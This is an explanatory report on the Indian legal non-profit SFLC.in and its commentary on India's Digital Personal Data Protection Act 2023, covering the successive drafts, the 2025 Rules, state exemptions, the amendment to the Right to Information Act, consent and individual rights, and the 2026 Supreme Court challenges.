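# SFLC.in and India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023, including its effect on AI training

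## SFLC.in and the making of India's data protection law

SFLC.in (Software Freedom Law Center, India) is a non-profit legal organisation in New Delhi that works on privacy, free speech and open-source software. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (the DPDP Act) is India's first general law on how companies and public bodies may use digital data about people. Parliament passed it in August 2023, after six years of work and four earlier versions. SFLC.in commented on the white paper that preceded the first draft and has continued to comment since, most recently when the government issued the detailed Rules under the Act in November 2025. It has complained mainly about how much discretion the law gives the government, the quality of the consent the law requires and the independence of the regulator. The Act also excludes much of the personal data that people have made public themselves,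 which matters a good deal to anyone training AI models on web text.

Most of the Act has yet to take effect. The main duties start on 13 May 2027.

### The organisation

SFLC.in grew out of the free software movement. In August 2010 the Software Freedom Law Center (2010), a New York group that gives legal help to open-source projects, announced a New Delhi office under the lawyer Mishi Choudhary. The new body was an independent society under Indian law, with funding from the New York centre's American donors and a grant from George Soros's Open Society Institute. It had the fairly narrow task of giving legal support to Indian institutions that use, develop or promote free software.

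The work has since expanded well beyond software licences. SFLC.in now describes itself as a donor-supported legal services organisation of lawyers, policy analysts, students and technologists. It gives free legal advice, trains people in digital security and keeps public trackers of internet shutdowns, court cases and the use of AI by Indian political parties. It holds special consultative status with the United Nations Economic and Social Council. It also challenges government measures, such as the railway ministry's demand that passengers verify their identity through Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, to book last-minute tickets.

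Choudhary no longer runs SFLC.in. According to SFLC.in's *Know Our Team*, she was president and legal director until she resigned in 2017, and is now general counsel at Virtru, a data encryption company. But *Mishi Choudhary*, her candidate profile for the council of IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, lists her as SFLC.in's founder and a board member. She may have given up her staff posts and kept a board seat, but neither profile confirms this.

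SFLC.in's legal director is Prasanth Sugathan, an engineer turned lawyer who has argued cases up to the Supreme Court and given evidence to parliamentary committees on internet law. His job title comes from SFLC.in's *Prasanth Sugathan in conversation with EFF* and from David Greene, who interviewed him for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group. Both sources are undated, so he may not have still held the post in late 2026.

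### The Puttaswamy judgment

In August 2017, nine judges of India's Supreme Court unanimously held that the Constitution protects privacy as a fundamental right. The case is named after K.S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge who had challenged Aadhaar. The government had argued in response that the Constitution contained no such right.

Under the ruling, the state may still limit privacy if the limit passes the proportionality test, which requires it to have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim and go no further than that aim requires. Suppose an agency wants phone location records to trace a bomber. A statute would have to give it the power to collect them. Catching the bomber is plainly a legitimate aim. Collecting records from the streets around the attack on the day it happened might well pass the last part of the test, but collecting records for the whole city and keeping them for ten years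 would be much harder to defend.

Arguments about the data protection law usually concern that last part, since a government can nearly always point to a statute and a respectable purpose. Surya (2023), in *The Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2023*, a brief for the institute PRS Legislative Research, doubts that the Act's exemptions for state agencies would satisfy it. In its comments on the final Rules, SFLC.in (2025) notes that they arrived eight years after the Puttaswamy judgment.

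### From the white paper to the Rules

In the summer of 2017, the central government appointed a committee of nine experts under B.N. Srikrishna, a former Supreme Court judge, to work out what a data protection law should contain. The committee published a white paper, and SFLC.in submitted comments on it in January 2018, asking for much shorter consent notices, among other things. The committee delivered its report and a draft Bill to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) on 27 July 2018.

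SFLC.in (2018) called the draft a good start but far from perfect. It welcomed the limits on what data organisations could collect and how long they could keep it, but objected that the Bill gave the central government too much power. It also made two other complaints, and the law later changed on both points.

SFLC.in objected to the data localisation rules in the 2018 Bill, which would have let personal data leave India only if a copy stayed behind and allowed the government to confine some categories to India altogether. SFLC.in thought this did nothing for users' privacy and would hurt smaller companies. The Act drops the general requirement and lets data go to any country unless the government restricts transfers to it. But Rule 13 of the final Rules still requires "significant data fiduciaries", the organisations that the government singles out for extra duties, to keep certain data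 in India. A government committee recommends which data.

SFLC.in's other complaint was about the criminal penalties in the 2018 Bill. Some offences carried up to five years in prison, and all of them were non-bailable. SFLC.in wanted criminal penalties only for selling personal data or offering it for sale. The Act goes further and uses only financial penalties. The law changed in the direction SFLC.in wanted on both points, but this does not show that SFLC.in caused the changes, since by its own account many others also commented on the white paper.

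The government introduced a revised Bill in December 2019 and sent it to a joint parliamentary committee. The committee reported in December 2021 and proposed its own version, which also covered non-personal data. The government withdrew the Bill in August 2022 and published a new draft that November.

SFLC.in's *A Ready Reckoner on proposed Data Protection laws in India* compares that 2022 draft with its three predecessors. It is undated, but it treats the 2022 draft as the current Bill, which places it before August 2023. The comparison mostly lists what the new draft left out. The draft covered only digital data and no longer defined sensitive personal data, biometric data, health data or financial data. It also left more of the important definitions to government notification. The 2018 Bill had set deadlines for commencement in the law itself, whereas the 2022 draft let the government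 bring each provision into force whenever it chose. SFLC.in highlighted this change because the starting date determines when people can use their rights.

The government introduced the final Bill on 3 August 2023, and it became law eight days later, on 11 August, with the open-ended commencement clause unchanged. MeitY did not publish draft Rules until 3 January 2025, and invited comments until 5 March. SFLC.in (2025) welcomed the consultation, submitted detailed comments and hoped that the ministry would run the process transparently.

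The consultation's effect on the Rules is debatable. Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025), a government explainer, reports 6,915 submissions and says they played a key role in shaping the final Rules. SFLC.in compared the final Rules with the draft and found no substantive change in eight of the 23 rules. Three of those eight deal with the regulator's salaries, meetings and digital office, which weakens the finding as evidence that the consultation had little effect.

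| Date | Text or event | SFLC.in's response |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | Srikrishna committee's white paper | Comments, January 2018 |
| July 2018 | Personal Data Protection Bill, 2018 | Commentary by SFLC.in, 2018 |
| December 2019 | Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019 | Covered later in the *Ready Reckoner* |
| December 2021 | Joint parliamentary committee's version | Covered later in the *Ready Reckoner* |
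| August 2022 | Government withdraws the 2019 Bill | No new text to review |
| November 2022 | Draft Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2022 | *Ready Reckoner* by SFLC.in, undated (between November 2022 and August 2023) |
| August 2023 | DPDP Act | Commencement discussed in the November 2025 comments |
| January 2025 | Draft DPDP Rules | Comments by SFLC.in, 2025 |
| November 2025 | Final DPDP Rules | Initial comments by SFLC.in, November 2025 |

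### How the Act works

The Act protects the "data principal", the person whom personal data is about, by regulating the "data fiduciary", whoever decides why and how to process that data. *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023) defines "person" to include the State, so government bodies, like companies, are data fiduciaries unless an exemption applies. A firm that hires a contractor to process data remains responsible for what the contractor does with it.

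The Act covers digital personal data processed in India, including digitised paper records. It applies to processing abroad only if the processing relates to offering goods or services to people in India. The 2022 draft also covered foreign companies that profiled people in India without selling them anything. The Act does not cover data that an individual handles for personal or domestic purposes, or data that was made public by the data principal or under a legal duty to publish.

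Where the Act applies, a data fiduciary needs a lawful purpose, which the Act defines as any purpose the law does not expressly forbid, and one of two grounds for processing personal data.

The first is consent, which must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and which covers only the data needed for the stated purpose. In one of the Act's illustrations, a user agrees to give a telemedicine app access to her phone contacts. Her consent does not cover the contacts, because the app can provide medical consultations without them.

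The alternative to consent in that sense is a closed list of "certain legitimate uses". A pharmacy may send a receipt to the phone number a customer volunteers for that purpose. An employer may process staff data for employment purposes or to guard against corporate espionage. The list also covers medical emergencies, epidemics, disasters, court orders and a broad set of state functions, including the payment of benefits. The 2022 draft also allowed processing for any "fair and reasonable purpose" that passed a balancing of interests. The Act has no equivalent, so a company whose purpose is not on the list must get consent or rely on an exemption.

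Enforcement falls to a new regulator, the Data Protection Board, which can impose a penalty only if it concludes after an inquiry that a breach is significant. The ceilings depend on the duty:

| Breach | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Failure to take reasonable security safeguards | 250 crore rupees |
| Failure to report a data breach | 200 crore rupees |
| Breach of the duties concerning children's data | 200 crore rupees |
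| Breach of the extra duties of significant data fiduciaries | 150 crore rupees |
| Most other breaches | 50 crore rupees |
| Breach by a data principal of her own duties, such as filing a false complaint | 10,000 rupees |

A crore is ten million, so the top figure is 2.5 billion rupees. The government may raise any of these ceilings by notification to as much as double the original amount. All the money goes to the state.

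For a large company, the Act's maximum penalty of 250 crore rupees is milder than what the Srikrishna committee had proposed. SFLC.in described the highest penalty under the 2018 Bill as 15 crore rupees or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Four per cent exceeds 250 crore once turnover passes 6,250 crore rupees, and the biggest technology companies earn many times that.

### What is in force in December 2026

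The government brought the Act into force in three steps, counted from 13 November 2025. (The Press Information Bureau dates the Rules to 14 November, but the official timetable runs from the 13th.)

The first step, on that day, brought into force the definitions, the provisions that set up the Board and most of the government's rule-making powers. It also brought into force the amendment to the Right to Information Act, the law under which citizens request documents from public authorities. The amendment's new limit on disclosing personal information therefore took effect eighteen months ahead of the privacy rights in the data protection law. Bar and Bench's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* (2025) reports that the corresponding rules, covering definitions and the Board's structure and procedure, also applied at once.

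Registration of consent managers, licensed companies through which people will be able to give, track and withdraw consent in one place, began on 13 November 2026. Only one of the Board's powers started that day, the power to inquire into a consent manager's breach of its registration conditions. SFLC.in had overstated this by writing that the Board's "Powers and Functions" would start then.

The rest of the Act takes effect on 13 May 2027, including the provisions on its scope, consent and notice, legitimate uses, individual rights, exemptions, complaints and penalties. India Code lists section 36, on the government's power to demand information, and section 37, on its power to block a repeat offender's service, under both the first commencement date and the last. The rule on demanding information takes effect in May 2027, so the later date looks more likely for section 36.

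On 22 January 2026, MeitY met Meta, Google, Apple and others to propose shorter compliance deadlines, according to *MeitY considers reducing DPDPA compliance timelines* (2026), a note from the Indian policy institute Takshashila. The rules on cross-border transfers and government demands for information would have applied immediately, along with the exemptions for state agencies and research. A duty to retain data for government access would have followed after three months, and the extra duties of significant data fiduciaries after twelve months instead of eighteen. Takshashila thought the plan was close to unworkable for smaller firms.

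The main timetable appears unchanged. IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reported on 14 November 2026 that a ministry statement still gave 13 May 2027 as the start date for individual rights, the duties of data fiduciaries and the Board's inquiries and penalties. The statement did not address the January proposals individually. India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) describes an autumn 2026 order on data audits and on consent for children and people with disabilities.

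Even the November 2026 step is only partly working. Companies with a net worth of at least 2 crore rupees can now apply to become consent managers, and the Board is supposed to decide on their applications. But MeitY opened the application portal without having named any Board members (Rijo, *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*, 2026). It had advertised the posts in May, and an official told Hindustan Times that the appointments were still not final on 14 November (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026).

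Until May 2027, people in India have to rely on the law that the Act will replace, section 43A of the Information Technology Act, 2000, and its accompanying rules. SFLC.in described these in 2018 as the only data protection in Indian law. Section 43A covers only sensitive personal data, and its repeal takes effect on the same day as the new rights.

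## Government exemptions and the change to the Right to Information Act

SFLC.in has complained since 2018 that the law gives the central government too much power. The clearest example is the clause that lets the government exempt a public body from the entire law on security grounds. Without an exemption, an intelligence agency would be a data fiduciary like any company.

### The security exemption

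Every version of the law has offered security agencies some way out, but the conditions have changed a good deal.

| Text | What releases a state body | Conditions in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 Bill, sections 42 and 43 | A law that authorises the processing | The procedure in that law, necessity and proportionality |
| 2019 Bill, section 35 | An order of the central government | Written reasons, and safeguards to be set by rules |
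| 2021 committee version | An order of the central government | As in 2019, plus a fair, reasonable and proportionate procedure |
| 2022 draft, clause 18(2) | A notification by the central government | A security or public-order ground |
| DPDP Act, section 17(2)(a) | A notification by the central government | A security or public-order ground |

In its 2018 commentary, SFLC.in objected that the first version of the Bill did not cover surveillance and the interception of communications, which a leaked 2011 privacy Bill had covered. SFLC.in began to treat the 2018 wording as a benchmark only after later drafts had weakened it.

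The 2018 Bill required Parliament to pass a law before an agency could be exempted from most of the Bill's duties. In a major change, section 35 of the 2019 Bill let the government exempt any agency from all or part of the Bill by its own order. SFLC.in's *Key Changes in the Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019* argued that this would enable three surveillance projects: NATGRID, which links databases for intelligence and police agencies; the Central Monitoring System (CMS), which intercepts phone and internet traffic; and a planned nationwide facial recognition programme. SFLC.in wanted judicial oversight of government access and pointed out that the Srikrishna committee had considered access without safeguards potentially unconstitutional.

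The claim about the three projects is a little too strong, because an agency exempt from data protection duties still needs a statute that allows it to intercept calls. But the exemption does remove the rules on what happens to the data afterwards, such as how long an agency may keep a face scan and whether it must tell anyone about a leak.

The joint parliamentary committee restored the word "proportionate" in 2021, but applied it only to the procedure an agency had to follow, so the government did not have to show that exempting the agency was itself proportionate. The 2022 draft dropped that wording, and SFLC.in's *Major Highlights* (2022) objected that the exemption now conflicted with the proportionality test in the Puttaswamy judgment.

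SFLC.in's *Ready Reckoner* said that the 2022 draft exempted state bodies from the whole law "on default", with no need for a law or a government direction. This is wrong about the main exemption, because clause 18(2) required the central government to issue a notification. SFLC.in's own *Major Highlights* had described the clause as a power of the central government to exempt departments. The exemption in the Act also covers only "such instrumentality of the State as the Central Government may notify", so an agency that the government has not named remains subject to the law.

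Two narrower exemptions in the Act apply by default. Section 17(1)(c) covers anyone who processes data to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute an offence. For example, a police force investigating a burglary is exempt from the rules on consent and the individual's rights of access and correction without a notification, but it must still keep the data secure. SFLC.in correctly identified the other default exemption, which is from the duty to erase data.

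A notified body gets a much broader exemption than the police do. None of the Act applies to its exempt processing, not even the duties to keep data secure and report breaches. If it passes data to the central government, the government's use of that data is exempt too. The phrase "in the interests of" security could describe either the reason for notifying the body or the processing that the exemption covers. On the first reading, the body's staff records would be exempt along with its intelligence files.

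Section 41, as published on India Code, requires the government to lay before Parliament its rules and its notifications on foreign transfers and penalty ceilings, but not its exemption notifications. The Act also drops the 2019 Bill's requirement that the government give written reasons for an exemption. On this point it offers a weaker safeguard than the Bill, which SFLC.in criticised over surveillance.

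### The government's defence

The joint parliamentary committee, chaired when it reported by P.P. Chaudhary of the ruling party, defended the power to exempt agencies as necessary for security work, but thought the state should use it only in exceptional circumstances. According to SFLC.in, the committee also wanted the Bill to limit government surveillance of data stored in India strictly to what was necessary.

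This answers part of the objection. The Act gives the exemption a basis in statute, and its grounds (sovereignty, security, foreign relations, public order and incitement to related offences) closely follow those on which the Constitution lets the state restrict speech. A court would probably accept them as legitimate aims. But the committee's main response to whether the exemption goes further than necessary was that it expected restraint. The Act does not mention exceptional circumstances. It also does not require the government to consider whether an agency could do its job with a narrower exemption, such as one from giving notice but not from keeping data secure.

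A court can still apply the proportionality test to a particular notification, or to what an agency does under it, so the missing words do not settle whether the exemption is constitutional. In practice, though, a person with no right to ask what data an agency holds may never learn that there is anything to challenge.

### The state's other powers

Most public bodies will never need a security exemption, because the Act already gives them easier terms than companies get.

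Under section 7(b), the state can use personal data without fresh consent to provide a subsidy, benefit, service, certificate, licence or permit. The person must have earlier agreed to the use of her data for such a purpose, or the data must already be in a state database that the government has notified. In the Act's illustration, a pregnant woman signs up for maternity benefits through an app, and the government may then use her data to check whether she qualifies for other benefits. Rule 5 sets standards for this processing, including that the state should use only the data it needs. SFLC.in found no substantive change between the draft and final versions of the rule.

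Section 7(c) is broader and lets a state body process data for any function it has under any law. SFLC.in had criticised the matching clause in the 2022 draft, contrasting it with the 2019 and 2021 versions, which it read as allowing such processing only if a law required it. Under the Act, a law need only create the function. For example, if a statute makes a city council responsible for schools, the council can process pupils' data for that function even if the statute never mentions data.

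Section 17(4) exempts every state body from having to erase data, whether the data has served its purpose or a person has asked for its erasure. State bodies also don't have to correct data on request, unless they use it to make a decision that affects the person. SFLC.in argued in 2022 that the exemption from erasure contradicts the principle that an organisation should hold data only for the purpose it was collected for. The state has good reasons to keep some records, such as land titles and pension contributions, but the Act already lets any data fiduciary keep data when another law requires it. Section 17(4) therefore matters mainly for records that no law requires the state to keep.

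The remaining powers concern data that companies hold. Section 36 lets the central government demand information from any data fiduciary or online intermediary "for the purposes of this Act". Rule 23 implements this power through a schedule of purposes that includes national security and the state's functions under other laws, which is a broad reading of that phrase. Rule 23(2) bars the company from telling the person concerned about the demand if doing so would be likely to affect sovereignty or security.

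Rule 8(3) requires data fiduciaries to keep personal data, the associated traffic data and other processing logs for at least a year, for the purposes in the same schedule. If a woman closes her dating app account and withdraws her consent, the company would normally have to erase her data, but the Act makes an exception where another legal duty requires the company to keep it. Her profile and the logs would therefore stay on the company's servers for at least a year, and the government could ask for them without her knowing.

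In its November 2025 comments, SFLC.in was restrained about both rules. It described Rule 8(3) as a new legal mandate and did not criticise it. On Rule 23, it noted that the schedule had not changed, and that the final text defined "intermediary" by reference to the Information Technology Act and dropped a line tying the provision of information to obligations under "Section 26". That number looks like a mistake for section 36, since section 26 covers the powers of the Board's chairperson. The deletion probably changes little, because section 36 creates the obligation whether or not the rule mentions it.

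### Section 8(1)(j) before and after

These provisions let the state obtain and keep more personal data. Section 44(3) of the Act also lets it disclose less by amending section 8(1)(j) of the RTI Act, the exemption that public authorities use to refuse requests for personal information.

| | Before 13 November 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| What the clause exempts | Personal information unrelated to any public activity or interest, or whose release would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy | "Information which relates to personal information" |
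| Public interest inside the clause | The information officer or appellate authority could release it if the larger public interest justified this | No such test |
| Comparison with legislators | Officials could not refuse a citizen what they could not refuse Parliament or a state legislature | No such rule |
| Section 8(2), a separate override | A public authority may release exempt information if the public interest outweighs the harm | Unchanged |

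The 2018 Bill had proposed a milder exemption, for personal data whose release was likely to harm the person concerned. SFLC.in noted at the time that even this would widen the grounds for refusing requests. Its *Ready Reckoner* mentions no change to the RTI Act in the 2019 or 2021 versions, and describes the 2022 draft as completely barring the disclosure of personal information. Section 44(3) has the same effect on clause (j). It also covers paper files, although the rest of the 2023 Act deals only with digital data.

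The new wording makes it easier for officials to withhold welfare lists. For example, a villager who suspects that a local official is collecting pensions in the names of dead people might ask for the names of everyone on the pension roll. Under the old clause, the information officer first had to ask whether the names related to a public activity. Spending public money is plainly a public activity, so there was a good case for releasing them. The officer could still have withheld bank account numbers, or the names on a list that would reveal who had HIV. Under the new clause, the officer can apply the exemption without asking about public activity, because a list of names relates to personal information.

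The villager's remaining argument is section 8(2), but the two sides disagree about the law. In its November 2025 comments, SFLC.in wrote that the amended clause bars disclosure even when it would be in the public interest. In February 2026, The Hindu reported on a legal opinion that it attributed to the Attorney General, R. Venkataramani, who declined to confirm that he had written it. According to the opinion, section 8(2) "mandates disclosure of exempted information whenever public interest outweighs harm", so the amendment weakens neither accountability nor transparency.

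SFLC.in's sentence is correct about clause (j), but wrong if it refers to the RTI Act as a whole. The DPDP Act prevails over other laws where they conflict, but there is no obvious conflict here. Section 44(3) of the DPDP Act replaces only clause (j) and leaves section 8(2) of the RTI Act unchanged. Section 7(c) of the DPDP Act also lets a public body release personal data without consent when a law gives it that function.

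The opinion also overstates its case. Under section 8(2), a public authority "may allow access", and Business Standard's *RTI vs privacy* (2026) likewise describes the section as permitting disclosure. Indian courts do sometimes read "may" as "must" when a power exists for the public's benefit. If the Supreme Court read section 8(2) that way, the amendment would do much less damage than its critics fear.

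Even then the villager would be worse off than before. Under the old clause, information tied to a public activity could fall outside the exemption without anyone weighing public interest against harm. Now all personal information starts out exempt, and the applicant has to show that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the harm. The old clause also named the information officer as the one to decide, while section 8(2) gives the decision to the "public authority", which here is the body she suspects.

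### The challenges in the Supreme Court

Venkatesh Nayak, a transparency campaigner, challenged the amendment in the Supreme Court on 2 February 2026. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2026), his petition also challenges the exemptions in sections 17(1)(c) and 17(2), the power to demand information under section 36 and the secrecy provision in Rule 23(2). He argues that the exemptions could create a surveillance regime without safeguards or review. SFLC.in made a similar criticism of the 2019 Bill. *Case Brief on Venkatesh Nayak*, by the Indian data security industry body DSCI, lists four connected petitions, including one by the National Campaign for People's Right to Information. Neither source names SFLC.in as a petitioner.

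On 16 February the court asked the government to respond, referred the case to a larger bench and refused to suspend the amendment. Chief Justice Surya Kant said the court could not stay legislation before reaching a definite conclusion, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to DPDP Act*. He also saw a need to define "personal information", which the new clause uses but the DPDP Act does not define.

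At the hearing on 7 August, Prashant Bhushan, for the petitioners, relied on a 2019 judgment in which the Supreme Court had worked out the balance between privacy and the right to information under the old clause. He said that officials could now withhold even pending criminal charges against a public servant, or details of ration cards. Supreme Court Observer reports that Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked whether Parliament could impose "a blanket prohibition on disclosure of all digital personal information" or had to take a proportionate approach. Roy's *Can there be blanket ban on disclosure of personal information?* also quotes the judge as saying that the state appeared to have chosen a more cautious approach, which the court would have to test. The government's lawyer promised a written reply within two weeks.

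The answer to the judge's question may depend on section 8(2). If that section gives citizens a right to disclosure in the public interest, the government can argue that there is no blanket prohibition. If it only lets officials choose whether to disclose, the petitioners have the stronger argument.

In another petition, the petitioners ask the court to declare that the DPDP Act does not affect the state's duty under the RTI Act to publish information without waiting for a request, including beneficiary data and muster rolls, which are the attendance records of public works schemes (Metro Vaartha). The text of the DPDP Act gives them some support, since it does not apply to personal data that someone has published under a legal duty.

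The Digital News Publishers Association, which represents 21 media outlets, joined in October and argued that the Act could obstruct investigative reporting. Its concern goes beyond RTI requests, because a reporter who holds digital files on a politician may also be a data fiduciary. At the August hearing, another lawyer had said that journalists would need a person's consent before publishing and would later have to erase the material if that person asked. The 2018 Bill exempted journalism from most of its duties, but the Act has no equivalent exemption.

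On 27 October the court asked the government to respond to this petition and to a request to suspend the challenged provisions, according to Hindustan Times' *Data protection law challenge* (2026). It scheduled the petition for 17 November, along with the pending cases (Deccan Chronicle's *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law* (2026)). No stay or judgment had been reported by early December 2026, so the amendment appears to remain in force.

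Kumar (2026) reports in *DPDP Act does not curtail freedom of press* that IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw rejected the publishers' criticism the day after the October hearing but said the government was open to amending the Act.

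## Consent, individual rights and the regulator, from the drafts to the 2025 Rules

Few companies qualify for exemptions like those for state bodies, so from May 2027 most will need a person's consent before using their data. As early as 2018, SFLC.in doubted that such consent would mean much, because hardly anyone reads the notices that come with it.

### Notice, consent and withdrawal

Section 5 of the Act requires a company that asks for consent to give the person a notice describing the data and the purpose. The notice must also explain how to withdraw consent, raise a grievance with the company and complain to the Board. The person can read it in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the Constitution's Eighth Schedule. In a dispute, the company has to prove that it gave the notice and obtained consent.

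SFLC.in had proposed a short notice with five items in its comments on the white paper: the purpose, how long the company would keep the data, who else might receive it, the person's rights over it, and how to complain. Everything else would sit behind a "More information" link. The 2018 Bill instead treated consent as informed once the company had supplied a long list of details, which SFLC.in thought even knowledgeable people would skip.

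The Act's notice is about as short as the one SFLC.in wanted, but it leaves out how long the company will keep the data and who else will get it. Those details could easily change someone's mind about consenting. A runner might give a fitness app her location but refuse if she knew that an insurer would receive it too. Under the Act, she can find out who has her data only by making an access request after she has consented.

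The Act matches more of SFLC.in's later comments. The 2022 draft required the notice to describe only the data and the purpose, and SFLC.in asked for it to include contact details and information on grievances and withdrawing consent. Sections 5 and 6(3) of the Act now require all of these. People outside the ministry cannot trace the change to SFLC.in because, according to Deccan Herald's *Glaring gaps, missing pieces in draft data protection bill* (2022), the government said it would not disclose the comments on that draft.

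SFLC.in noted that the final Rules also changed Rule 3, which now requires a "specific" description of the goods, services or uses involved instead of the itemised one required in the draft. This matters less because the rule still requires an itemised description of the personal data itself, as the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, points out in a statement carried by NewsClick.

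A person can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be about as easy as consenting was. But section 6(5) makes her bear the consequences of withdrawing. SFLC.in warned in 2022 that a similar clause could deter people from doing so. In the Act's illustration, an online shop may stop taking a customer's orders once she withdraws consent, but it must still deliver what she has paid for. The clause is wider than that example, and a shop might rely on it to cut off a customer who only wanted to stop marketing emails. She could argue that if she had to accept marketing to buy anything, her consent was never "unconditional", as section 6(1) requires.

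People will also be able to handle all this through consent managers. When the idea first appeared in the 2019 Bill, SFLC.in accepted that it might reduce consent fatigue but feared that the metadata could form a detailed profile of someone's life online. Rijo explains that the Act makes consent managers accountable to the individual, whereas the consent tools on European websites serve the site's owner. That accountability gives managers less reason to exploit the metadata, though the metadata will still exist.

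### From deemed consent to legitimate uses

The 2022 draft treated people as having consented in a long list of situations, such as medical emergencies. SFLC.in called this "deemed consent" erroneous. It argued that consent reflects a person's agency and control over her information, so a law that deems her to have consented should also give her that control, including the power to withdraw consent. SFLC.in wanted the law to separate consent from other grounds for using personal data, as the 2019 Bill had. Doctors treating an unconscious patient, for example, have good reason to look at her records even though she has not consented.

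Section 7 of the Act is titled "certain legitimate uses" and keeps most of the grounds listed in the 2022 draft. The Act drops the "public interest" ground, which covered purposes such as fraud detection and mergers, and the catch-all for fair and reasonable purposes. Section 17 brings back some of what was dropped as exemptions, for example for court-approved mergers and checks on people who default on loans.

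The Act also changes the rule on data that people volunteer. According to SFLC.in's *Ready Reckoner*, the rule in the 2022 draft depended on whether a person would reasonably be expected to provide the data. Under Section 7(a), it depends on whether she has told the company that she does not consent, which gives her a way to opt out.

She may not get a notice, however. SFLC.in had complained that the 2022 draft tied notices to requests for consent, so companies relying on deemed consent could collect data without telling anyone. Section 5 of the Act has the same gap. It is unclear whether section 7(a) requires a notice. The section refers to a "specified purpose", which the Act defines as the purpose mentioned in the notice, but its example of a pharmacy sending a receipt involves no notice.

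The new name also gives people no more of the control SFLC.in cared about. The rights of access, correction and erasure in sections 11 and 12 cover only data that a person consented to share or volunteered under section 7(a). If an employer keeps attendance records under the employment ground and uses them to decide on a promotion, it must make sure they are accurate, but the employee has no right under the Act to see them or have them corrected.

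### What SFLC.in asked for and what people got

| Demand | Act and Rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A right to erasure (2018) | Section 8(7) requires erasure once the purpose is over; section 12 lets people request it for consented or volunteered data; section 17(4) exempts the state | Partly met |
| A complete copy of one's data (2018) | Section 11(1)(a) gives a summary | Lost |
| Data portability (2018 and 2022) | No such right | Lost |
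| A right to object (2022) | No general right, only withdrawal under section 6(4) and the opt-out in section 7(a) | Lost |
| Breach notice to the people affected (2018) | Section 8(6) | Met |
| A separate class for sensitive data (2022) | None; sensitivity is a factor in designating significant data fiduciaries under section 10(1)(a) | Lost |
| Compensation (2022) | None; section 44(2)(a) repeals the existing provision | Lost |
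| No compulsory local storage (2018) | Section 16 has no general requirement, but Rule 13 allows one for significant data fiduciaries | Partly met |

The clear gain is in notifying people of data breaches. Under the 2018 Bill, the regulator would have decided whether victims needed to be told, and SFLC.in objected that people might hear nothing even when they needed to act at once. Late in 2020, the security firm Cyble reported that someone was selling the details of about 20 million customers of the grocery service BigBasket. Deccan Herald describes two people who shared alerts about the leak that they had received months later from Firefox Monitor, a service that tracks breaches. Section 8(6) of the Act would require the company to tell every affected customer, however small the likely harm.

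The 2018 Bill had no right to erasure. The 2019 Bill added one, which SFLC.in welcomed. The 2022 draft let companies anonymise data instead of deleting it, but the Act requires them to erase it. The Act also addresses two smaller complaints from 2018: companies cannot refuse a correction because it isn't "necessary", and the sections on individual rights do not provide for fees.

Section 11 entitles people only to a summary of their data and the names of everyone the company has shared it with, although the Press Information Bureau tells citizens that they can ask for a copy. A lender could summarise its file as "income and contact details" without showing an applicant the wrong salary figure that led it to reject her loan. SFLC.in made the general point in 2018 that limits on what companies collect mean little if people can't see what has been collected. The government could fix this without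 going back to Parliament, since section 11 lets it prescribe further information that companies must provide.

Losing the right to claim compensation may hurt people most. Section 43A of the Information Technology Act lets people claim money from a company whose negligence with sensitive data causes them a wrongful loss. When the new Act repeals it in May 2027, a bank that leaks its customers' details could owe the government up to 250 crore rupees and the customers nothing under the data protection law. Section 39 of the new Act also stops civil courts from hearing matters within the Board's powers. A victim can hope at most for the Board to arrange mediation or accept a voluntary undertaking in which the company offers to pay.

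The repeal also removes the only legal category of sensitive data. The 2018 Bill would have extended that category to caste, tribe, religious belief and transgender status, among other things. The Act applies the same basic rules to caste as to any other personal data, although the Board must consider the type of data when it sets a penalty.

Data localisation requirements have loosened with nearly every draft. The 2019 Bill confined the storage requirement to sensitive and "critical" data, and the 2022 draft replaced it with a list of approved countries. The Act instead allows transfers unless the government restricts them, and SFLC.in observed that the final Rule 15 now does the same. Rule 13 remains the exception because it lets the government decide where data is stored, a decision SFLC.in had wanted users to make for their own data in 2019. The final Rules define the committee that will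 advise the government on Rule 13, which will include MeitY officials and may include officials from other ministries.

Honouring rights costs money, and SFLC.in has also worried about small firms. In 2022 it criticised the draft's "one-size-fits-all" approach and said that its open-ended start date gave small businesses no date to plan around. SFLC.in's news page lists press coverage of its views on how the Rules affect small firms, including an item headed "Smaller Firms Will Need Substantial Restructuring". The fixed timetable deals with the planning problem. On costs, section 17(3) lets the government exempt start-ups and other firms from giving notice, ensuring accuracy, erasing data and answering access requests. That would save them money, but their customers would lose the matching protections. Section 17(5) goes further and lets the government, for five years, suspend any provision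 for any company or class of companies.

### Children's data

The Act treats everyone under 18 as a child. A company needs a parent's verifiable consent before it uses a child's data, and it may not track children or target advertising at them. Mishi Choudhary, SFLC.in's founder, told Deccan Herald that the children's provisions were the "only good thing" in the 2022 draft. SFLC.in was less satisfied and wanted children to get more say over their data as they grew older. The Act lets the government lower the age for a particular company whose processing is "verifiably safe", but otherwise the parental consent rule is the same for everyone under 18.

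The Rules do not explain how a company should check that the adult giving permission is really the parent, a gap SFLC.in identified in the final Rule 10. According to *Verifiable consent for processing of personal data of child*, the company must check that the person "identifying herself as the parent" is an identifiable adult. It can use details it already holds, details she provides or a virtual token from an authorised body. A 15-year-old's 19-year-old cousin could pass that check. CCG Delhi, a research centre on communications law, had argued at the draft stage that the law must define how to establish the parental relationship and how to identify which users are children.

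To close the gap, companies would need birth certificates or access to family records as proof of parenthood, and they would end up holding far more data about children and parents. MeitY may have decided that some people falsely claiming to be parents was the lesser problem. Its autumn 2026 order, which India Briefing describes as clarifying consent for children, may have changed what companies have to do.

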